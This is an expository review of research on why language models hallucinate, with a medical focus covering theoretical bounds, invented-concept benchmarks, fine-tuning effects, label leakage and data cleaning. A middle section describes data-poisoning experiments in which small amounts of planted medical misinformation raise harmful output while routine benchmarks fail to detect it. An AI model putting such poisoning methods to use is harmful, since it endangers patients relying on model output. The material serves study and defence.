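Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were real combinations of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model learned from 10,000 examples and then generated 10,000 combinations, and any combination that was not real counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This less than one-for-one rise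 is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also increased.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates again hallucinated less. All of these models are tiny by current standards and the biographies follow templates, but the researchers controlled how often facts appeared in the training data, which is an advantage over tests of commercial chatbots.

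They also tested the effect of miscalibration, δ. If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making it overconfident about facts it has seen should reduce hallucination. In one of the T5 models, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training increased miscalibration and cut hallucination by roughly 40%.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model during training, which makes it attractive for patient data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the bigram experiment and found that the miscalibration caused by this method increased hallucination rather than reducing it. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate. A larger δ lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can still rise.

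### Where the bound does not apply

The singleton result covers only facts without a learnable pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast one-off details with grammar, which a model can learn from recurring examples and apply to sentences it has never seen. Arithmetic is similar. Medicine involves both kinds of information. A model can learn the general rule that drugs cleared by the kidneys need lower doses in kidney failure, but it can't use a rule to work out the date of a patient's last operation.

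Models also make mistakes on facts that follow a rule, and sparse data may not cause those mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The researchers conclude that if the two models had similar training data, the error came from DeepSeek-V3 itself. The Is-It-Valid bound also covers this case, because a poor model makes a poor classifier, but more training examples would not be the obvious remedy.

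The other limit is that the bound concerns base models. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. A more useful one could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and abstain from everything else. Neither would be calibrated in the sense of the proof, because "I don't know" is far more common in their output than in ordinary text. Their δ is therefore large, and the bound sets no minimum error rate above zero for them. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the "must" in their title. The chatbots that people use have all had further training, which can teach them to abstain, although tests that reward guessing discourage it.

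### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucinations, whatever its design, training data or instructions.

Their proof relies on diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They start with a numbered list of models, which can include every language model proposed so far, and a numbered list of all possible questions. They then define a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is wrong at least once in that world. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they make the correct answer to each question differ from the answer of every model whose number is no higher than the question's. The correct answer to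 question 100, for example, differs from the answers of models 1 to 100. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on every question after it.

The argument is valid, but it relies on a strict definition. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question and call any other output a hallucination. "I don't know" is therefore a hallucination unless it happens to be the correct answer, so a model can't avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues allow. Xu and colleagues also construct their imaginary world so that the models on the list fail. The proof doesn't show that a doctor or lawyer would ever ask the questions those models get wrong.

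Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of this theorem but dispute its practical importance, because an infinite set of errors can still be extremely unlikely. If someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads, the number of tosses could be any of infinitely many values above 20, but the chance of needing more than 20 is about one in a million. In the same way, a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks.

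Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can push the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, given enough good data. The data are good if the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model is asked in use, and if every training answer is acceptable. They assume nothing about grammar, meaning or the nature of truth. Their theorem and that of Xu and colleagues can both hold for the same model, because Xu and colleagues count the questions a model gets wrong, while Suzuki and colleagues weight them by how often they come up.

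For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the probability of a hallucination matters more than the number of possible hallucinations. But the proof by Suzuki and colleagues relies on a program that they don't recommend for practical use. The program memorises every question in its training data with its answer, and returns a blank for anything else. This works in theory because very long questions are rare, so it is enough to have seen nearly all the shorter ones. But even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, and Suzuki and colleagues concede that the amount of data required can be huge. They conclude that where hallucination is a real problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault, but their theorem doesn't show how much each contributes.

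A very low average hallucination rate can also hide a serious problem for patients with a rare disease. If one question in 10,000 concerns one such disease and the model gets every one of them wrong, its overall hallucination rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

Collecting more data reduces hallucination less than the theorem might suggest, because new data also contain new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural datasets, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents from their training text, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once.

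Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a simpler condition for hallucination than calibration. They call it innovation, meaning that a model produces statements that were not in its training data. In their setting, as in that of Kalai and Vempala, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing distinguishes the unseen true statements from the unseen false ones. A new statement is then almost certain to be false. Das and Srivastava prove that once a model innovates, more training data alone cannot eliminate its hallucinations. The memorising program avoids hallucinating because it never produces anything new except a blank, but it would be useless for summarising the record of a patient it had never encountered. Real models can do that because much of medicine and language follows patterns, which these proofs assume are absent.

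### Rare concepts and nonexistent ones

The bound applies only to base models, so experiments are needed to show how finished chatbots behave where training data are sparse. Testing them on rare facts is difficult because somebody has to know the right answers. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid this difficulty in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking about things that do not exist, so any information a model gives about them is false.

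Jung and Gonen's benchmark contains 62,411 invented concepts, which a program assembled from parts of real ones. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted that word for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events and works, it joined a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a rarer phrase, giving the imaginary conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". The medical terms include "levamisole dermatitis" and the legal ones "contempt bonis". The researchers discarded every candidate that appeared anywhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Two people rated a sample for plausibility and scored the invented terms about as high as rare real ones.

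Some questions were about whether the concept existed. Others presupposed that it did and were about what it meant, when it originated or where it was found. The hallucination rate is the share of answers in which the model did not abstain. Another language model judged whether each answer was an abstention, and its judgments agreed well with those of four human annotators.

Six widely used small models hallucinated in 16.2% of their answers when asked whether a concept existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Differences between models were large. Over all the questions, the rate was 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Jung and Gonen tested other models on a smaller set of about 1,000 terms, where the effect of the question was even clearer:

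| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (Alibaba) | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort (OpenAI) | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash usually did not treat a made-up concept as real when asked directly whether it existed, but when asked what the concept meant, it gave an explanation in two out of five cases. Missing knowledge alone can't account for the difference, because the same knowledge was missing both times. A doctor who misremembers a syndrome's name and asks how to treat it is therefore more likely to get an invented answer than one who asks whether the syndrome exists.

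Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably prevented hallucination. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explained 50.9% of the invented terms, almost twice as many as the version with 8 billion. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma hallucinated in 47.2% of answers, compared with 90.1% for the general model it is based on. But BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than its general counterpart (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did the legal model SaulLM (89.7% against 63.8%).

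These figures matter for real decisions only if models treat rare concepts much as they treat invented ones. To check this, Jung and Gonen added real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones that appeared at least 500 times. They compared how often eight models abstained, across four types of question and two sets of concepts. Abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen also sorted the abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or assuming a typing error. For every model, the mix of types for invented concepts was closer to the mix for rare concepts than to that for common ones. With common concepts, models more often accepted that the thing existed but declined to give a detail such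 as its date or place.

A high correlation means that a model that seldom abstains on invented concepts also seldom abstains on rare ones, but its answers about rare diseases may be right, so the 41.6% for Gemini is not an estimate of its error rate on those diseases. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, scored well partly because they abstained more often on common concepts too. Jung and Gonen also examined 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false information about related topics in 17% of them.

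Studies of real rare facts provide more direct evidence. Jung and Gonen cite several in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in the training data. In medicine, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models hallucinated more on rare conditions with sparse training coverage. Doctors are more likely to consult a model about such conditions than about common ones, and less likely to notice a wrong answer.

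## What happens when the training data are wrong?

Gaps in the training data cause errors even when everything in the data is true. The effect of false data is harder to isolate because nobody can list all the falsehoods in billions of web pages. Researchers therefore corrupt a known share of the data and compare the resulting model with one trained on clean data.

### False content in general training

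In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who plants medical misinformation where developers will later collect it. They replaced a small share of the tokens (words and word fragments) in The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with false medical content. They then trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on the result. Reviewers checked hundreds of generated passages for harmful statements without knowing which model had produced each one.

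Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made language models more likely to produce medical errors. Their paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, reports 4.8% more harmful content when vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. Most of the other tokens had nothing to do with vaccines, so misinformation made up a much larger share of the text on that topic. If only 4 million of the remaining tokens concerned vaccines, a fifth of the vaccine text would be false. The same amount of misinformation could do more damage on a topic with less coverage. Names of specific drugs were among the rarest medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, so training data may contain little accurate text to counter a false claim about a drug.

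The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical language models. One of these, MedQA, has 1,273 English test questions from professional medical exams. If ten of them concerned vaccines and a corrupted model got all ten wrong, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were also so small that they may have been close to guessing on exam questions, in which case corruption could not have lowered their scores much. They were base models, far smaller than current commercial chatbots, so the 4.8% is not an estimate for a chatbot a hospital might buy.

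Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined whether asking a model about a false fact reveals how much damage the fact has done. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered fact. For comparison, they trained copies of these models on matching text with the true capitals. The misinformed models favoured the false capital over the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

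The researchers then tested the models' knowledge in a simple decision game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. With the misinformed models, the rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, but it also picked other wrong cities, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third card. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, a loss of 26.4 percentage points, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Checking only for the false capital would have missed most of the additional errors.

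Teaching the model the truth afterwards did not always repair its decisions. In one experiment, further training on the true capitals made misinformed models favour them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet these models picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them; those models picked correctly in 82.7% of games after correction. The experiment used a single model in three runs.

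Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. A model trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

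In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that paired the correct figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" still led to the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers. A developer who corrected only the numbers in a dataset would have left that claim in place. The study covers one false story, but medical records contain similar errors, such as a correct lab value beside a wrong explanation of it.

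### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

A hospital or law firm is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested how the share of wrong answers in the fine-tuning data affects a model. In each run, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, on 6,000 examples from finance, health, law or coding, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. The incorrect examples were obviously wrong in some runs and subtly wrong in others, except in coding, where all the errors were obvious. Another language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous".

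Ouyang and colleagues call the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant in their results section and dramatic in their conclusion. Their tables are a better guide. For the runs with obvious errors, each cell below gives the number of poor or dangerous answers, then the number of excellent ones, out of about 100.

| Wrong training data | Finance | Health | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
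| 90% | 84 / 2 | 75 / 8 | 90 / 0 | 49 / 8 |
| 75% | 57 / 6 | 55 / 14 | 41 / 5 | 29 / 11 |
| 50% | 10 / 17 | 9 / 32 | 8 / 6 | 10 / 18 |
| 25% | 0 / 14 | 0 / 44 | 1 / 5 | 5 / 17 |
| 10% | 0 / 16 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 9 | 3 / 20 |
| No fine-tuning | 0 / 89 | 0 / 92 | 0 / 78 | 4 / 24 |

Bad answers remained rare when up to a quarter of the fine-tuning data were wrong. Excellent answers became much less common outside coding, but wrong data may not be the reason. The "100% correct" result comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and the researchers never fine-tuned the model on entirely correct data. Fine-tuning itself may have lowered the grades, for example by making answers shorter or plainer. In finance, excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 with 10% wrong data, but only to 14 with 25%. If the errors had caused the first drop, one would expect the additional errors to lower the number by more than two.

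Subtle errors are closer to hallucinations, since a user is more likely to believe them. One model trained mostly on subtly wrong legal data stated that US patents go to the first person to invent something, although the US has switched to a first-to-file system. A model trained mostly on obvious errors claimed that home insurance doesn't cover fire damage. With 75% of the legal data wrong, subtle errors led to 10 bad answers and obvious ones to 41. Subtle errors may do less harm, but the grading model may also have missed more of them, and no human experts checked its grades. The finance and health results for subtle errors are even less certain, because they rest on only about 50 answers per model.

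Wrong data in one field also affected answers in others. After training on finance data with 90% obvious errors, GPT-4o recommended pouring water on burning oil. The grading model rated 22.5% of its answers to such unrelated questions harmful, but rated none harmful when half of the finance data were correct. These results are less alarming than the paper's conclusion. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and so benefits if customers worry about data quality.

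### True facts that are new to the model

Fine-tuning can cause hallucinations even if every answer in the data is correct. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew the answers. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

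The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned many of them, they did almost no harm. After 50 passes through the data, the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the dataset that consisted of newly memorised unknown facts. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on facts the model had known very well was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after all 50 passes. It was 98.4% after fine-tuning on well-known facts for just as long.

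Gekhman and colleagues suggested that such training teaches a model to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. As evidence, they found that learning where unfamiliar places are located also made the model worse at answering questions about who founded an organisation. But they tested only one model, with short factual questions, and they could not rule out that the new facts had instead damaged the model's knowledge of old ones.

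Later work supports this second explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with three newer models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. In the main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training data rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

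To find out why learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. With a million new facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, and codes reduced it by no more than 4. Both kinds of name should have done similar damage if the model were merely learning to answer without knowledge or running out of storage space.

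Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model's memory as a set of vectors, one for each subject. Learning a new fact also changes the scores of possible answers for old subjects, in proportion to how much the vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, and training raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 1. The score of "Greece" for Milan then rises by 0.7. If "Italy" had been ahead by only 0.5, the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new subject were instead a random code whose vector overlapped with Milan's by 0.1, the score would rise by only 0.1, and the model would still answer "Italy".

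With many new facts, the risk of losing an old one depends on the ratio

*m* / (*η*√(*S*/*d*))

Here *m* is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors. *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The smaller the ratio, the greater the risk. This simplified model predicts which facts are more vulnerable, not exact rates. A test with 10,000 new facts matched its predictions. Accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points with realistic names and 2.1 points with codes, and the drop for names that mixed the two was in between. Many drug names resemble one another, so new drug facts might interfere with old ones in the same way, but this experiment used only place names.

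*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of new and known facts in the fine-tuning data also matters. The researchers invented people with four attributes, including university and field of study, and taught a model some of the facts about them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute were new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few new examples seriously reduced accuracy if the data included no known examples of the same kind. The model also gave less weight to the person's name in the question, which may explain why it confused one person with another.

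Both teams reduced the damage without removing the new facts. Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. This cut the loss on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing known facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss, so the benefit of adding them may depend on when and how developers do it.

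### Records with the wrong time

Time leakage occurs when a predictive model learns from wrongly timed records, and diagnosis codes are a common source of it. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that hospital coders usually assign these codes for billing after the patient has left, and that the codes don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis. The documentation of MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital records, warns against using a stay's codes to predict what happens during that stay. According to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, published prediction models may still have this flaw. One of the codes in question is brain death, which makes it easy for a model to predict that a patient will die.

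Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die in hospital. After their stays, coders record a cardiac arrest for 80 of the patients who died and for 20 of the 900 who survived. If software dates these codes to the time of admission, a model that relies on them alone gives patients with the code an 80% risk of death and everyone else a 2.2% risk. On test records with the same wrong dates, its AUROC is 0.89. But in real use, no patient has the code six hours after admission, so the model gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 2.2%, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

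Suppose also that 60 of the patients who died had low blood pressure on arrival, as did 180 of the survivors. A model that used only blood pressure would have an AUROC of 0.70, both in testing and at the bedside. A hospital that chose between the two models by their test results would pick the useless one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, measured this effect in the records of 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 3.2% died during their stay or within about a day of discharge. Their software, also called EHR2Trace, stores when each event happened and when the information became available. A model may use an event only if neither time is later than the prediction. For example, one patient's blood sample was taken 40 hours after admission, but the result arrived at 48 hours, so a prediction at 44 hours can't use the result.

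The researchers trained one version of a simple predictive model with every diagnosis from the stay dated to admission, and another with only the information available at the time. They tested predictions made six hours after admission:

| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Available information only | 0.642 |
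| Available information only | Available information only | 0.829 |

The model trained with backdated diagnoses looked excellent when it was tested with them. Without them, it did much worse than the model trained on available information, because it had learned to depend on the missing codes. At 48 hours the gap was still wide (0.694 against 0.863). Ignoring the delay in test results mattered far less. A third model, trained on events filtered only by when they happened, scored within 0.012 of the model trained on available information.

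These results come from past records and one type of model, logistic regression, and nobody used the predictions to treat patients. The study included only stays of at least 72 hours, although nobody can know six hours into a stay how long it will last. That selection applied to every version of the model, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

### Which defects do ordinary tests reveal?

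Ordinary tests work best when a defect is widespread and the test data don't share it. A test of about 100 questions was enough to expose fine-tuning data in which half the answers were obviously wrong. Developers can also easily detect the loss of old facts by retesting questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. If they test only the new facts, the training will appear to have succeeded.

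A model's test score can fall after further training even when the training data are true. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on false capitals, its score on MMLU, a general test with 14,042 questions, fell by 4.39 percentage points. Training on the true capitals lowered the score almost as much. The difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance, so the test detected the effect of further training but not of the false facts. Planted misinformation about one medical topic is similarly hard to find with a general exam, and even questions about that topic may not show how it affects decisions.

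Some data defects raise a model's test score, because the test records come from the same source as the training records and contain the same mistakes. Examples are backdated diagnoses and consistent labelling errors. Suppose that radiologists overlooked small fractures in 50 of 1,000 test scans and labelled those scans healthy. A model that overlooks the same 50 fractures but is otherwise right scores 100%, while one that reads every scan correctly scores 95%. A larger test set from the same hospital would probably contain the same kind of error. To find the mislabelled scans, the hospital would need independent experts to read them again. To detect backdated diagnoses, it would need records of when information became available.

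## Which changes to the training data reduce hallucination?

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by deleting statements from the training data that the model's input does not support, adding examples of cases that the data barely cover, or training the model on more text from its field. Deleting unsupported statements has the most direct evidence, although the studies are small.

### Removing unsupported statements

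When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor often writes a short summary of what happened and what the patient should do next. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, wanted language models to draft these summaries. They used MIMIC-IV-Note, a database of 331,793 deidentified notes from a Boston hospital. The model's input was the "brief hospital course", a technical account of the stay that averages about 550 words. The doctor's discharge instructions, about 110 words long, served as the target summary.

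The doctors who wrote those instructions knew things that were not in the brief hospital course. Suppose a doctor and a diabetic patient agree just before discharge to double her metformin dose, and the doctor mentions this in the instructions. The remark is true, but nothing in the model's input supports it. A model trained on many such pairs learns that summaries for diabetic patients contain dose changes, and it may then invent one for a patient whose dose stayed the same. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore count such remarks as hallucinations for training purposes, while stressing that they are usually not mistakes by the doctor.

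Two sixth-year medical students marked every such statement in 100 doctor-written summaries. They found 286, of which 271 had no support in the input and 15 contradicted it. None contradicted general medical knowledge. The researchers then deleted or replaced the marked passages by hand.

They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on the 100 original summaries and another copy on the 100 cleaned ones. They gave GPT-4 five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples in its prompt. Each of the five set-ups summarised the same 20 hospital stays. The students then counted the hallucinations in the summaries, which were shuffled to hide which model had written each one.

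| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary (standard deviation) | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 (2.39) | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 (1.99) | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 (0.86) | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.82 |

Cleaning the data cut Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% without causing the model to leave out more key facts. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported statements about medication from 9 to 1. In one example from the paper, the version trained on the original summaries told a patient to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the input did not support. Hegselmann and colleagues consider most of the additions in that example reasonable advice, but a patient might act on an invented dose.

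GPT-4 produced 9 hallucinations in 20 summaries when given no examples, 14 when given five original examples, and 8 when given five cleaned ones. Cleaning mostly undid the increase that the original examples had caused, so a hospital could have had nearly the same benefit by giving GPT-4 no examples.

These numbers are also uncertain, because hallucinations varied widely from one summary to the next. Treating the two sets of Llama 2 summaries as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of cleaning that runs from about 0.4 more hallucinations per summary to 2.5 fewer. Both sets cover the same patients, so a paired analysis might narrow that interval. The counts depend on judgment. In the generated summaries, both students independently marked only 59% of the hallucinations in the final count.

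Cleaning by hand is slow. Each student spent 30 hours marking the 100 doctor-written summaries and another 6 reaching agreement. Including the work on the generated summaries, the annotation took 70 hours per student. Hegselmann and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a substitute, but it found only about a fifth of the hallucinations in the doctors' summaries, and only about a fifth of the passages it flagged were hallucinations.

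A small clean dataset may still work better than a large uncleaned one. The researchers also trained LED, an older summarisation model, on 20,942 uncleaned summaries. Medical raters gave its output a median of 3 out of 5 for consistency with the source, compared with 4 for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 100 cleaned and polished summaries. The two models differ in much more than their data, so this comparison is only suggestive. Automatic measures of overlap with the doctors' wording can be misleading, because a model scores well by imitating the doctors, including their unsupported remarks. On these measures, a version of LED trained on 80,140 summaries beat both Llama 2 and GPT-4.

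### Later tests

The closest follow-up supports half of the original finding. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used the same Boston data and annotation rules with a newer and smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in the model's summaries before fine-tuning and 57 after it was fine-tuned on doctor-written summaries. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. The clinicians rated the fine-tuned model's summaries as more fluent (4.53 out of 5, up from 4.05) but less consistent with the source (3.03, down from 4.08). Greater fluency could make the additional errors harder for a patient to notice.

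This confirms that uncleaned summaries can teach a model to add unsupported statements. It doesn't show that cleaning them helps, because Seethakantha and colleagues never fine-tuned the model on cleaned summaries. Instead, they created pairs of texts without labeling them by hand. A program flagged suspicious passages in the model's own drafts, the model revised them, and each draft and its revision became a pair. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred version of a text and less likely to produce the rejected one.

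Preference training reduced the number of hallucinations from 29 to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions of the source stayed at 8. This may be because the program that flagged passages matched medical concepts in the summary to those in the source, and a summary can contradict its source while using the same concepts. The gain also varied between models. In tests with a single clinician, the count fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

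Older and larger tests of the same idea come from radiology, where reports often mention earlier scans that the model never receives. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) tested both rewriting the training reports with a language model and deleting the words that refer to earlier scans. A report system retrained on the edited data scored better on clinical measures than earlier systems.

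Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, used the much cruder method of deleting every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar". Without this step, 43.0% of the reports their model wrote referred to earlier exams. The deletion cut such references by 99.8%, but it also reduced the clinical accuracy of the reports by 4.0%. The model's AUROC for classifying diseases in the images rose slightly, from 0.787 to 0.793.

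A keyword filter is easy to run, but it misses some references to earlier exams, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, had GPT-4 edit the reports line by line. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", for example, and deleted lines that meant nothing without the earlier scan. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, but preference training on 19,806 pairs of original and edited reports still reduced lines mentioning earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, with no loss on measures of clinical accuracy. Incomplete cleaning can therefore still be useful, at least when training also penalises the unwanted version.

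References to earlier scans are unusually easy to find because they use a small set of words. An invented drug dose in a discharge summary is harder to find because it looks like any other dose, so a developer has to compare every statement with the source.

Cleaner data can also improve the programs that detect hallucinations. *CuraView* (2026) compared versions of such a detector on the F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that are correct. The score rose from 0.554 without fine-tuning to 0.803 after fine-tuning on the original data and 0.831 after fine-tuning on curated data, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning itself rather than from curation.

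### Filling gaps in coverage

Deleting bad statements does not help with cases that are missing from the data. A developer can show the model the existing rare examples more often (resampling) or collect new ones. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested both methods outside medicine, on world models, which predict what will happen after a given action, in this case as video. A world model hallucinates when its video looks convincing but departs from what would really happen, for instance when a ball that has left the court in Pong reappears in play.

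Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot-arm exercises, walking and Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing. The 20 tasks with the most footage accounted for 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least for only 0.7%. Standard training picks frames at random, so it rarely uses the tasks with little footage. The researchers instead gave every task equal weight, which raised the bottom 20's share of the frames used in training to about 10%.

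On the 200 familiar tasks, resampling reduced the squared error of the predicted video by about 18% (a gain of 0.88 decibels). It also made the predictions more sensitive to the actions the model received. On the 10 unfamiliar tasks, resampling did not make the video more accurate. With or without it, the squared error was about 18 times that of simply repeating the last frame.

The same limit would apply to patient records. If 5 of 10,000 patients have a certain rare disease, a developer can show the model their records 100 times as often, but the model still has only five patients to learn from and may memorise their records. If no patient in the data has the disease, the developer has no records of it to repeat.

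To fill the remaining gaps, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings for each unfamiliar task. They had found three warning signs that each correlated strongly (about 0.80) with the model's errors. One sign is how much the model's internal code for a predicted scene changes when the code is turned into an image and back. It barely changes unless the scene is unfamiliar. To decide what to record, they had the model simulate several courses of action and then carried out the one with the strongest warning sign.

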